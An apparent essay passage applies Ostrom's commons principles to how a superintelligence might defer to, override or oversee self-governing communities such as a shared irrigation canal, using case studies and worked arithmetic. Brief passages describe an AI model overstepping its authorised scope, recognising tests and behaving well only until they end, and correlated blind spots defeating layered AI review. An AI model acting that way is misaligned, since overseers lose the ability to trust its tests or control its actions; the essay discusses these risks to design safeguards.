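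### Four arrangements for the quarrel over the lent turn

Ana and Bruno's quarrel could go to a forum in any of four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens to the quarrel | Likely failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine decides | It rules on the lent turn at once | Its rulings replace the households' own rules | Nobody at the meeting can explain a recent ruling |
| The machine advises a local panel | Neighbours rule after reading its advice | The panel copies the advice, or ignores it | The panel changes its mind in nearly every disagreement, or in none |
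| A local panel decides, with appeal to the machine | Neighbours rule, and the loser may appeal | Every loser appeals, so the panel's ruling is a formality | Appeals follow most rulings |
| The parties choose | Ana and Bruno agree on a forum | The stronger party dictates the choice | Poor households always end up before the same panel |

Letting the superintelligence decide suits emergencies and disputes about measurement, and would also suit a household with good reason to fear its neighbours. But the superintelligence would decide the case of the lent turn before anyone had asked the households what they wanted the rule to be.

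A panel that takes advice from a machine could ignore it or defer to it too readily. *Man and machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes the measured effect of such advice on bail and sentencing decisions as modest or nonexistent. Those tools were far less capable than a superintelligence, which a panel of farmers might hardly dare to contradict. The panel could check how often it defers by writing down its own view before it reads the advice. If it agrees with the system in 60 cases out of 100 beforehand and in 98 afterwards, it has given way in 38 of the 40 cases where they differed. That would be reassuring in cases about water flows but worrying in cases about what neighbours owe each other.

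The main difficulty with appeals is that a loser risks nothing by appealing. The households could require a deposit of a day's work, worth 10, and return it if the appeal succeeds. With 30 at stake, a loser with a 20 per cent chance of winning would expect to gain 6 and forfeit 8, so she would accept the ruling. With an 80 per cent chance, she would expect to gain 24 and forfeit 2, so she would appeal. A household with nobody fit to work would need an exemption.

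The parties' choice between the machine and a panel may not remain free, although leaving it to them sounds the most respectful option. If everyone knows that the machine gets the facts right, a farmer with a good case will ask for it, and asking for the panel will begin to look like an admission that one's case is weak. A landlord could also write his preferred panel into a tenant's lease. And if one party wants the machine and the other wants the panel, the community still needs a rule for deciding which one hears the case.

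For most quarrels, the local panel with an appeal is the best starting point. The machine would give both sides the facts beforehand, and the households would draw the panel by lot, as in Murcia, leaving out relatives of the parties. The appeal should cover mistakes of fact, bias, refusal to hear someone, and breaches of individuals' protections against the community. It should not cover what a lent turn means, because the machine would then be making the rule. If Ana thinks the panel got that wrong, she can propose a different rule at the yearly meeting. This division would fail if the panel presented its prejudices as interpretation, so the published count of who wins matters most in cases that nobody can appeal.

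## Recognising a community's right to govern itself

Ostrom's seventh principle is that outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions. A local panel can settle a dispute over a lent irrigation turn, for example, only if no higher authority overturns its ruling. Villages have often had some protection even from hostile governments, because those governments lacked the staff to run every forest and canal. A superintelligence would not have that limit, so a community's self-government would depend on the superintelligence choosing not to interfere.

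### Forests and fisheries without recognition

Nepal's government nationalised the country's forests in 1957, officially to protect them. Until then, many villages had controlled cutting in their forests. Ostrom cites Donald Messerschmidt's report that villagers began to overuse the forests systematically once the law took effect. The usual explanation is that they felt they had lost control of the forests and distrusted the government's management. In 1978 the government began encouraging the return of forest land to villages, with promising results for replanting.

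Ostrom describes similar results in Thailand, Niger and India. Governments issued elaborate forest rules but could not employ enough foresters to enforce them, and they paid the foresters so little that bribery became common. The villages' limits on cutting no longer applied, and no effective limits replaced them.

Ostrom's fishery case is Port Lameron, a pseudonym for a group of harbours in Nova Scotia. The fishers there divided a zone about 25 kilometres deep and 20 kilometres long by type of gear, so that one kind of net did not foul another. When a man from a neighbouring harbour set his line across a local fisher's, the local complained over the radio, other listeners backed him up, and the man apologised. Canada's federal government, however, treated the whole coast as open to anyone it did not regulate. Some fishers applied for licences they did not need because they expected limits.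 In Newfoundland, the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, though one economist estimated that only 11,197 were fishing.

Before Newfoundland joined Canada in 1949, its authorities had written local fishing rules into law. According to the SES Library, a collection of case records at Arizona State University, policies for offshore fishing and economic development ended Newfoundland's community institutions for inshore cod fishing after 1960.

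Ostrom called Port Lameron's rules fragile because the government did not recognise them. Barnett and Anderies (2014), in *Weak feedbacks, governance mismatches, and the robustness of social-ecological systems*, went back to see what had happened. Fishers complained that others now set lobster traps right beside or even on top of theirs, which was once punished under local custom. A federal boundary cut the harbour off from part of its old fishing grounds. About 71 per cent of the fishers surveyed paid dues to a fishing organisation, but 61 per cent seldom or never attended meetings, and many said that attending changed nothing. Lack of recognition was only one cause; larger boats had also brought fishers from different ports onto the same distant grounds.

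Recognition alone does not make a community succeed. In Ostrom's comparison, groundwater users in California's Mojave area had a recognised right to organise and still failed to stop overuse.

### Land titles in the Brazilian Amazon

Baragwanath and Bayi (2020), in *Collective property rights reduce deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, estimated the average effect of recognising Indigenous territories on deforestation, which case studies cannot show. A territory passes through several legal stages, which can take up to 25 years, and gains full collective rights only when the president signs a decree called homologation. They used satellite data from 1982 to 2016 to compare land just inside a territory's border with land just outside it. Soil and access should be similar on both sides, so a difference in deforestation that appears only after the decree is probably due to the decree, provided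 the timing of the decree was unrelated to deforestation trends.

The Hoover Institution's summary of this research, *Stronger Property Rights Slow Deforestation in the Amazon*, gives the results for land near the border in the five years after the decree.

| Status of the territory | Change in deforestation |
|---|---|
| Homologated | 2 percentage points lower, from a baseline of 3 per cent |
| Declared but not yet homologated | 0.2 points lower |
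| Never homologated | No change |

By 2016, 487 territories had received the homologation decree and 239 had not. A follow-up study, *Collective Property Rights Lead to Secondary Forest Growth in the Brazilian Amazon* (Baragwanath, Shinde and Bayi, 2023), found that homologation also increased forest regrowth.

BenYishay, Heuser and colleagues (2016) report the main contrary result in *Indigenous Land Rights and Deforestation*. They found no effect on forest cover from a programme that formalised the land rights of 106 Indigenous communities between 1995 and 2008, even where communities had also received help with patrols. Comparable communities without formal rights had lost little forest, so there was little loss for the programme to prevent.

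The studies may disagree because BenYishay and colleagues looked mainly at demarcation, an earlier stage. UC San Diego's *Indigenous Property Rights Protect the Amazon Rainforest*, a press release on the 2020 study, stresses that the benefit appears at the final stage. But 81 of the 106 communities in BenYishay's study had also completed registration, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The studies also measured forest differently. BenYishay's team used a greenness index, which may miss some clearing if crops or grass replace the trees.

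A comparison across a border can also exaggerate the benefit. If a decree reduces deforestation inside the border from 3 to 2 per cent, but the loggers move across and raise it outside from 3 to 4 per cent, the gap is 2 points even though no forest has been saved overall.

Later work mostly supports a benefit, though perhaps a smaller one. *Formal designation of Brazilian indigenous lands linked to small but consistent reductions in deforestation* covers all of Brazil from 1986 to 2021. Benzeev, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing tenure of Indigenous lands improved forest outcomes in the Atlantic Forest*, found a benefit in a different region. Some of the benefit may come simply from settling who owns the land. Pacheco and Meyer (2022), in *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts*, found that in most settings untitled public land had more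 deforestation than land under any other form of tenure, including private ownership.

Homologation also brings a community federal enforcement against intruders, but that enforcement can weaken while the community keeps its title. Mongabay's *Study confirms surge in deforestation in Indigenous lands under Bolsonaro* (2023) reports that deforestation inside Indigenous lands in the Brazilian Amazon rose by 129 per cent between 2013 and 2021, mainly through illegal extraction, ranching and land grabbing. Carbon Brief's *Amazon's least-deforested areas are due to 'vital role' of Indigenous peoples* describes research that linked heavier losses in 2018–21 to weaker environmental protection under President Jair Bolsonaro.

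To give a community what these territories received, a superintelligence would therefore have to promise to leave it alone and also keep intruders out, without using that job as a reason to take over the community's internal affairs.

### Why recognition matters more under a stronger authority

In Mongabay's *Where Indigenous land rights prevail in Brazil, so does nature, study finds* (2023), a Tupi-Guarani leader describes the school and reforestation that secure land made possible, and worries that the government could revoke her people's rights again. Governments have revoked recognition before. In 1953 the U.S. Congress adopted a policy of ending the special legal status of Indian tribes, and more than 100 tribes and bands lost it over the next decade or so. The Menominee of Wisconsin lost theirs in 1961 and regained it in 1973 after campaigning for its return.

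A weak government may also have to give back what it takes. Nationalisation worked so badly in Nepal that the government had good reason to return the forests. If a superintelligence took over a forest and managed it well, no such failure would force it to give the forest back.

A superintelligence might have less reason to take over, since it would not need timber revenue or fear a rival village leader. But a well-meaning system that could see a village managing its forest badly would still have a reason to intervene every year.

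Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* explains why bargaining does not solve the problem. If Coase's argument applied to politics, rulers and subjects would always agree on efficient policies and divide the gains. They often fail to agree because, as Krier acknowledged, no outside enforcer can hold a ruler to his promises.

Suppose the twenty households on the canal produce a harvest worth 2,000 a year, and a superintelligence could raise it to 3,000 by running the canal itself. Its operator offers the households 2,500 a year and would keep 500, so both would gain. But once the operator controls the gates, it could pay the households only 1,500. Over 20 years, they would gain 10,000 if the operator kept its promise and lose 10,000 if it paid the lower amount from the start. They should refuse if they think the chance of a broken promise is above 50 per cent. If they could take the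 gates back after one bad year, a broken promise would cost them only 500, and the offer would be worth accepting unless that chance was above 95 per cent.

The operator therefore also benefits from being unable to keep the gates by force, because otherwise the households may never agree. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports the general point, since groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves, even if only some players had them. But an experimenter can make a player's commitment binding, and perhaps nobody can do that with a superintelligence's.

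### Living by another's leave

A deeper objection draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him, and he has reason to flatter the master and avoid offending him. Pettit calls this domination. On this view, households that run their canal only because a superintelligence chooses not to interfere are not free, however well it treats them.

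Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom depends on how likely interference is. On this view, if the system will almost certainly never interfere with the gates, the households have lost almost no freedom. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody can fully escape domination, because any group strong enough to restrain a ruler could also dominate one of its own members, as nineteen of these households could dominate the twentieth.

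Simpson's objection is a good reason not to demand perfect protection. But the nineteen would first have to agree, and some might refuse or warn the victim, whereas a superintelligence would need nobody's agreement. Carter and Kramer may be right that probability matters, but the households would have little basis for estimating it if they couldn't understand the system or test what it would do.

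### Making recognition hard to withdraw

One remedy is to entrench the limits so that the system cannot change them by itself. A change might require five years' notice and the consent of most of the communities concerned. But somebody still has to enforce the limits. Giving the households the only keys to mechanical locks on their gates would help a little. A superintelligence could probably get past the locks, but the households would see that it had broken its promise. The entrenched text should include a way to correct it, or a badly drafted limit could become permanent.

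Another remedy is to divide control. Suppose nobody may override a community unless three bodies agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an unjustified override. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve is 0.1 per cent. If all three rely on copies of the same AI model, they may make the same mistake, and that chance could be close to 10 per cent. Dividing control also delays help that people need. If each body independently approves a justified override 90 per cent of the time, all three approve it only 73 per cent of the time.

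It would be better still if people could verify that the system was disposed to keep its promise. That would largely answer Acemoglu, because the households could trust the promise without an outside enforcer. It would not fully answer Pettit, because whoever could retrain the system could still change its disposition. The households would also need to know that no single company, government or AI system could retrain it. Nobody can yet verify this kind of disposition by inspecting an AI model.

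### What AI developers have published

The nearest existing promises are in the documents where AI developers describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to honour existing boundaries, institutions and ways of life, and to be wary of making the world more uniform. It also asks them not to help anyone gain power illegitimately. Its tests of legitimacy include whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether its holder acts openly.

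These tests would suit a superintelligence that defers to community rules, but they do not give a community authority over the model. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from the businesses that build on it and from users. A village outside these groups could only hope the model would give its rules enough weight. Anthropic also expects to revise the document, so the promise depends on the company as well as the model.

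OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as revised in September 2025, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules at the top, followed by those of developers and users. It also requires a model that works independently to stay within an agreed scope, which includes limits on side effects. A self-governing community has no rank of its own, though a developer could write the community's rules into that scope.

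Whether a model respects such a limit is a separate question. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, the failure matters for the deferring role, because deferring consists largely of staying within limits that others set. Tests can catch such a failure, but a superintelligence might recognise a test and behave well only until it ended, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

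### How recognition can change a community

Even an authority that keeps its promise can alter the community it recognises. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani described an extreme case in *Citizen and Subject* (1996). Under indirect rule, colonial governments in Africa governed most rural people through chiefs, whom they claimed to recognise as the traditional authorities. Custom had previously come from several sources that could disagree, such as clans, age groups and women's groups. Officials enforced the chiefs' version as customary law, and appointed chiefs in some places that had had none. A chief could make rules, judge cases, collect taxes and punish people. Because his power now came from the colonial government, he needed his people's support less.

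A well-intentioned superintelligence could make some of the same mistakes as colonial governments, even though it would not share their desire for labour, taxes and order, because it would also have to decide who speaks for the community and which version of a custom to record. For example, once it had recorded that the lower irrigation gates open last, households might stop making the exceptions they had always made for a sick neighbour.

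Maine's lobster fishery is a milder case, under a government with better intentions. Barnett and Anderies compare it favourably with Port Lameron because the state recognised customary rules and, from 1995, let fishers help run local zones. But only licence holders, usually boat captains, could vote. They voted by anonymous postal ballot, and captains used their votes to strengthen their own position, while crew members and other residents had no say. The zones were also larger than the old harbour territories, and some captains thought a licence let them fish anywhere in the zone.

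Ostrom (2000) pointed out in *Reformulating the Commons* that outside enforcement can make such dominance cheaper. Suppose 12 of the households want a schedule that gives each of them 10 more a year but makes each of the other eight lose 20. Together, the 12 gain 120 and the others lose 160. If enforcing it against unwilling neighbours would cost the 12 more than they gain, say 130, they will drop the idea. If a superintelligence enforces for free whatever the community decides, they will adopt it.

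The system could reduce this danger by recording several versions of a custom when people disagree about it, and by letting the households amend the record without the system's approval. It should also hear from people who hold no office, because relying on the same few people to say what the community wants may turn them into chiefs.

### The right to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued that the higher authority should do very little about unfair rules inside a community. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he wrote that a free society lets people form groups with almost any rules, provided that members may leave. Members may lose a great deal by leaving, but in his view they are still free to go. He also thought that a government powerful enough to reform every group would be more dangerous than the groups, an argument that applies more strongly to a superintelligence.

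Kukathas had made the same case in earlier articles, which the feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin answered in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up thinking that a decent woman could not leave. She added that people who cannot credibly threaten to leave also have less influence if they stay.

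In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tries to design a society in which people can realistically leave their community. He imagines an endless supply of islands, where any group can found a community under its own rules. A central government keeps the communities from harming one another, guarantees that anyone can leave, and makes sure that children learn about the other communities.

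A commons is harder to leave than an imaginary island, because people cannot take a river or a pasture with them. Suppose a household's field is worth 1,000 with canal water and 200 without it, and the other members refuse to approve any buyer for the household's water right. The household would lose 800 by leaving, so the majority could impose losses of almost 800 before the household would go. If a public fund offered 950 for the field and the water right together, the majority could impose losses of only about 50.

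Anyone designing such a fund would also have to consider the people who stay. If five of the 20 households left, the remaining 15 would have to share the 160 days of canal maintenance, almost 11 days each instead of eight. Selling the vacated fields to new members would restore the labour, but the remaining households would have to accept newcomers they might not have chosen.

### The girls who watch the gates

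The right to leave does little for a child, or for an adult who wants to stay and be treated better. Suppose a canal community has asked the superintelligence to keep out of its affairs, and its members watch the gates themselves. By custom, unmarried girls aged 13 and over keep the daytime watch, so three girls each miss 80 of the 200 school days a year. One of them, aged 14, privately asks the superintelligence for help. She doesn't want to leave home, and her parents and most of the neighbours defend the custom.

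The U.S. Supreme Court considered a related conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Amish parents had withdrawn their children from school at 14 and 15, although state law required attendance until 16. The court ruled for the parents, partly because high school threatened the Amish way of life. Justice Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the court should hear what the children wanted.

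Suppose the rights floor on the canal guarantees every child enough schooling by the age of 16 to earn a living elsewhere. The system must first find out whether the girls are falling short. If two of them are two years behind but the third has kept up by studying at night, the guarantee protects only the two. It also doesn't forbid the community to give the work only to girls. Many people would consider that unjust, but if they want the floor to forbid it, they should say so when they write it. If the system forbade it without such a rule, it would be adding its own moral views to the limits it had agreed to.

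One of the two girls may say she is happy with the arrangement. The system should listen, but her answer can't settle the matter, because the schooling protects choices she will make as an adult, and at 14 she may never have met anyone who left the community.

The system should then tell the community what has to change and let it choose how. The adults could take over the two girls' 160 days of watching, which would add eight days of work a year, worth 80, for each household. The community could also move the lessons to the evening or put mechanical meters on the gates. The system should not press its own offer to watch the gates for free, because a community that wanted to keep the system out would then have to choose between giving up 80 per household and inviting it in as enforcer.

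The community might refuse every option because it expects educated girls to leave. It could be right, and if enough of them left, the community might not survive. Anyone who adopts this floor has to accept that risk. The community may teach its faith and try to persuade its daughters to stay, but it may not keep them by leaving them unable to live anywhere else.

If the community still refuses, the system could make sure that the two girls reach their lessons, while leaving the water schedule, the fines and the membership list alone. People outside the community should hear its appeal before the system acts, since a few weeks' delay would do the girls little harm, but a girl in danger of violence would need help at once.

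The girl who complained will go on living among her neighbours, so how the system learns of problems also matters. Her neighbours will have less reason to suspect that anyone asked for help if the system checks every child's progress on the same dates each year and, unless someone is in danger, acts only after those checks.

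## Dividing authority among levels

The twenty households on the canal and the fifteen downstream share a river, and neither group can decide alone how much the other may take. Under Ostrom's eighth principle, users of a resource that is part of a larger system organise in nested layers, from small groups up to bodies that cover the whole system. This principle had the weakest statistical support of the eight in the test by Cox and his colleagues, so the case for it depends largely on the reasoning behind it.

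### How the levels work at Bacarra

Ostrom described the nine Philippine *zanjeras* that share a bamboo dam. *Ilocano Irrigation* (Lewis 1991), an anthropologist's account of fieldwork in the same district, describes a separate and much looser federation of about fifty *zanjeras*. Together, the two accounts describe five levels of authority.

| Level | What it does |
|---|---|
| Work team of 5 to 10 members | Maintains the smaller canals |
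| *Zanjera* of 20 to 73 members | Elects officers, keeps its own accounts, divides water among its fields |
| Board of the nine *zanjeras* | Decides when to rebuild the shared dam |
| Federation of about fifty *zanjeras* | Deals with the government, arbitrates between *zanjeras*, supervises their elections |
| Court | Gives binding rulings |

Rebuilding the dam takes several hundred people about a week. They divide the dam into seven sections, one for each work team, so every team can see the others' progress. In a severe drought, the *zanjeras* at the tail of the shared irrigation system may, by agreement, take all its water for several nights in a row. They send teams upstream to close the other outlets and guard them.

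Two *zanjeras* first try to settle a dispute themselves. If they can't, either can ask the federation to arbitrate. The arbitrator may not belong to either *zanjera* or lead an important ally of one, and neither side has to accept the recommendation. Going to court is a rare last resort. In one case, a typhoon shifted the creek that marked a boundary, and one *zanjera* lost several hectares. The federation proposed returning the fields to it and giving its neighbour the old creek bed. Both refused, and the case was still in court in 1978.

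The upper levels have little power of their own. The federation owns no land or water and cannot force its members to pay their dues. Arrangements for sharing dams change with the river. The *zanjera* Danao shared a dam with one other *zanjera* in 1963, with two in 1970 and with three in 1978, when it was planning to go back to sharing with one.

The SES Library describes a system with the same structure at Dingras, in the same province as Bacarra. It covers about 1,500 hectares and has 32 subunits with their own leaders. The canal branches form the next level up, and the system as a whole is the level above that.

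### Which reasons survive at zero cost

One reason for having levels is that small groups cooperate more easily. The nine *zanjeras* had 431 shareholders in 1980. If every shareholder had to reach an understanding with every other, there would be 92,665 pairs, but the nine heads form only 36. A superintelligence could handle all 92,665, so this reason would matter much less. It may not have been the main reason even at Bacarra. Lewis quotes Robert Siy's conclusion that the nine joined together when their survival was at stake, not for small economies of scale.

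Small teams may also motivate people. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies Ostrom's principles to firms that use AI agents. In his model, competition within a group may favour selfish behaviour, while competition between groups often favours cooperation. The teams at the dam competed, although nobody measured whether this made them work harder. If a superintelligence rebuilt the dam with machines, the teams would no longer have this work to do or compete over.

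Higher levels also deal with spillovers. If an upstream canal takes extra water worth 400 to its members and a downstream canal loses 600, the upstream members could vote for it unanimously, with perfect information, and the river's users would still be 200 worse off overall. If bargaining took no time or effort, the downstream canal could pay the upstream one 500 to leave the water alone. But someone would still have to settle who has the right to the water and then enforce the deal, so this reason for higher levels would remain.

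Overlapping levels can also catch one another's errors. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that the duplication reformers saw as waste can make government more reliable. At Bacarra, a lower level doubted a higher level's plan but couldn't stop it. In 1975, government engineers announced that a single concrete intake would serve four *zanjeras* that had been using three dams. The *zanjeras*' officers were concerned, but the engineers went ahead. The intake failed within a season, when floodwater from a typhoon cut away the bank behind it. The *zanjeras* quickly rebuilt a dam of the old kind because they still knew how. A level therefore needs its own knowledge to catch another's errors, along with either the power to stop a bad decision or the means to recover from one.

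### When one system runs every level

The arithmetic for three bodies that must approve an override also applies to three levels that review each decision. If each level misses 10 per cent of serious errors and the misses are independent, 0.1 per cent get past all three. The figure rises to 10 per cent if one superintelligence runs every level and misses the same errors at each. A household that appealed a canal-level decision to the river authority would then have its appeal reviewed by the same system that made the decision.

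Most arrangements would fall between these extremes. In the following table, each level still misses 10 per cent of serious errors, but all levels miss some of the same errors, for the same reason.

| Serious errors that every level misses for the same reason | Errors that get past three levels | Errors that get past six levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
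| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the levels share even a small blind spot, it soon outweighs everything else, and adding levels doesn't remove it. A designer would therefore gain more by making the levels different from one another than by adding more.

One way to do that is to use separate AI systems from different developers. The communities would have to pay for several systems and decide what happens when they disagree. The systems might also be less independent than they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Those models were far weaker than a superintelligence, so the figure may not apply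 to one, but the findings are a reason to test the systems' independence before relying on it.

Another remedy is to keep people in charge of some levels. They would miss more errors than a superintelligence, but probably different ones. Suppose the system reviews 1,000 decisions in a year, of which 20 are seriously wrong, and catches 18 of the errors. A human panel that spots half of the remaining two catches one more, whereas a second copy of the system would catch none. If the panel also objects to 5 per cent of the 980 sound decisions, it starts 49 needless disputes. If each dispute takes a day's work, worth 10 units of money, the total cost is 490 units, so the panel is worthwhile only if a serious error costs more than that. The panel should therefore review changes to water shares and leave the exact length of each gate opening to the system. It also needs its own sources of information,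 because if it reads only the system's summaries, it will miss the same errors.

The third remedy is an outside audit. The federation at Bacarra does something similar when its officers, who come from other *zanjeras*, supervise an election. At one in 1978, they read out the votes while somebody recorded each one on a board in public. Auditors from elsewhere have less stake in the result, but they know less about the place and usually arrive after the damage has begun. With one audit a year, an error would run for six months on average before anyone found it. If the system's operator could choose or dismiss the auditors, they would not be independent either.

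### Krier's layers and the missing middle

Krier proposes nested layers of authority over personal AI agents. The outermost layer is the law, under which no agent may help its user commit fraud or obtain material for a biological weapon. Within the law, each company that provides agents sets its own terms, and customers who find them too restrictive can switch to a competitor. The innermost layer is the individual, whom the agent serves as a personal advocate. Krier describes three layers for simplicity but says there could be many more.

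None of the three layers is a community like the one that shares the canal. Suppose a household's agent works out that opening the gate early would gain the household 30. If neither the law nor the provider's terms cover canal turns, none of the three layers requires the agent to wait. In Ostrom's arrangement, the canal community's rules bind the household and the state recognises those rules, so a self-governing group forms a level between the individual and the government.

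Krier does include groups elsewhere in his essay, such as bargaining clubs and agents that act for a whole neighbourhood. But his clubs are voluntary, whereas a *zanjera* can fine members who miss work on the dam. He also relies on competition to keep providers honest, because their customers can leave very easily. A household can't move its field to another river, so competition would do little to restrain an unfair majority on its canal.

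The two designs can be combined. If the state recognised the canal's rules as law, Krier's outermost layer would require every agent to respect them. The household's agent should still be free to argue against a rule, appeal a fine or help the household leave, because otherwise the majority would control the household's advocate.

Krier also argues that failure would be less catastrophic with millions of separate agents than with a single central system. But he expects many of those agents to be based on a few common models. If all twenty households used agents based on the same model, a fault in that model could affect every gate on the same night.

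### A procedure for assigning decisions

A community could use four steps to decide which level should handle a decision.

1. Find out who bears the effects. The superintelligence can draw up a list, but people must be able to add themselves to it.
2. Start at the lowest level that includes those people.
3. Move the decision up only for a stated spillover or a breach of the rights floor. The higher level should say who is being harmed, and take only the authority it needs to stop that harm.
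4. Set a date for the decision to move back down. The higher level can keep it longer only by showing that the reason still applies.

The last step matters because authority often stays where it has been moved. Irrigators in Alicante, Spain, built the Tibi Dam in 1594. The crown took it over in 1739 and returned it in 1840, but the farmers could not choose the officers of their own irrigation body for another 25 years.

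Whoever applies the procedure also has power over the result. In 1976, the provincial irrigation office listed 32 *zanjeras* in Bacarra, while the federation counted 47 members. The government recognised only one group per dam, although many *zanjeras* shared dams. The federation's officers argued the point with an engineer over a meal of roast pig, and he gave way because the rule was impossible to enforce. A superintelligence could have enforced it, so when people disagree about which level should make a decision, a panel from other canals should settle the disagreement instead of the system.

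#### Turn order

If the canal draws the same amount from the river at the same times, a new order of turns affects only the twenty households, so their meeting decides it. Two neighbours can swap turns without asking the meeting if the swap affects no one else. If a new schedule left the fifteen downstream households short every night, the river authority could set a minimum night flow below the canal, but the twenty households would still decide the order of turns.

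#### A new upstream dam

The irrigators at Bacarra formed their federation in the 1930s to stop a government dam upriver, but they failed, and the dam diverted water they could have used in the dry season. The farmers who receive diverted water also have a claim to it. One government system in the area serves 3,500 of them, according to the SES Library's *Laoag-Vintar government irrigation system, Laoag City and Vintar municipality, Ilocos Norte, Philippines*.

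The river is the lowest level that includes both the upstream farms and the downstream households. Suppose a dam would bring 100 farms 30 a year each, or 3,000 in total, and cost 35 households 40 each, or 1,400 in total. The farms would win a vote by 100 to 35, so moving the decision to the right level would not protect the households. To protect them, the river's rules would need to guarantee a minimum dry-season flow, or compensation, before any vote.

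Decisions about running the dam can move back to a lower level once it is built, though the decision to build it cannot. After five years, the river authority might keep control of the minimum flow and let users of the upstream canals decide when to release the rest of the water.

#### A pollutant in the river

If pesticide enters the river, it could reach everyone downstream within hours and threaten their drinking water, leaving no time to seek approval at each level. The river's communities should authorise the superintelligence in advance to close the gates and warn people. This emergency order should expire after 48 hours unless the river authority renews it.

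A separate laboratory should test the water before the gates reopen, because a fault in the system's sensors could keep the gates closed needlessly or open them too soon. The users of the canal where the spill happened can then decide how to penalise the household that spilled the pesticide. The river authority should still set the rules on storing pesticide near the water, since carelessness on one canal would harm people downstream.
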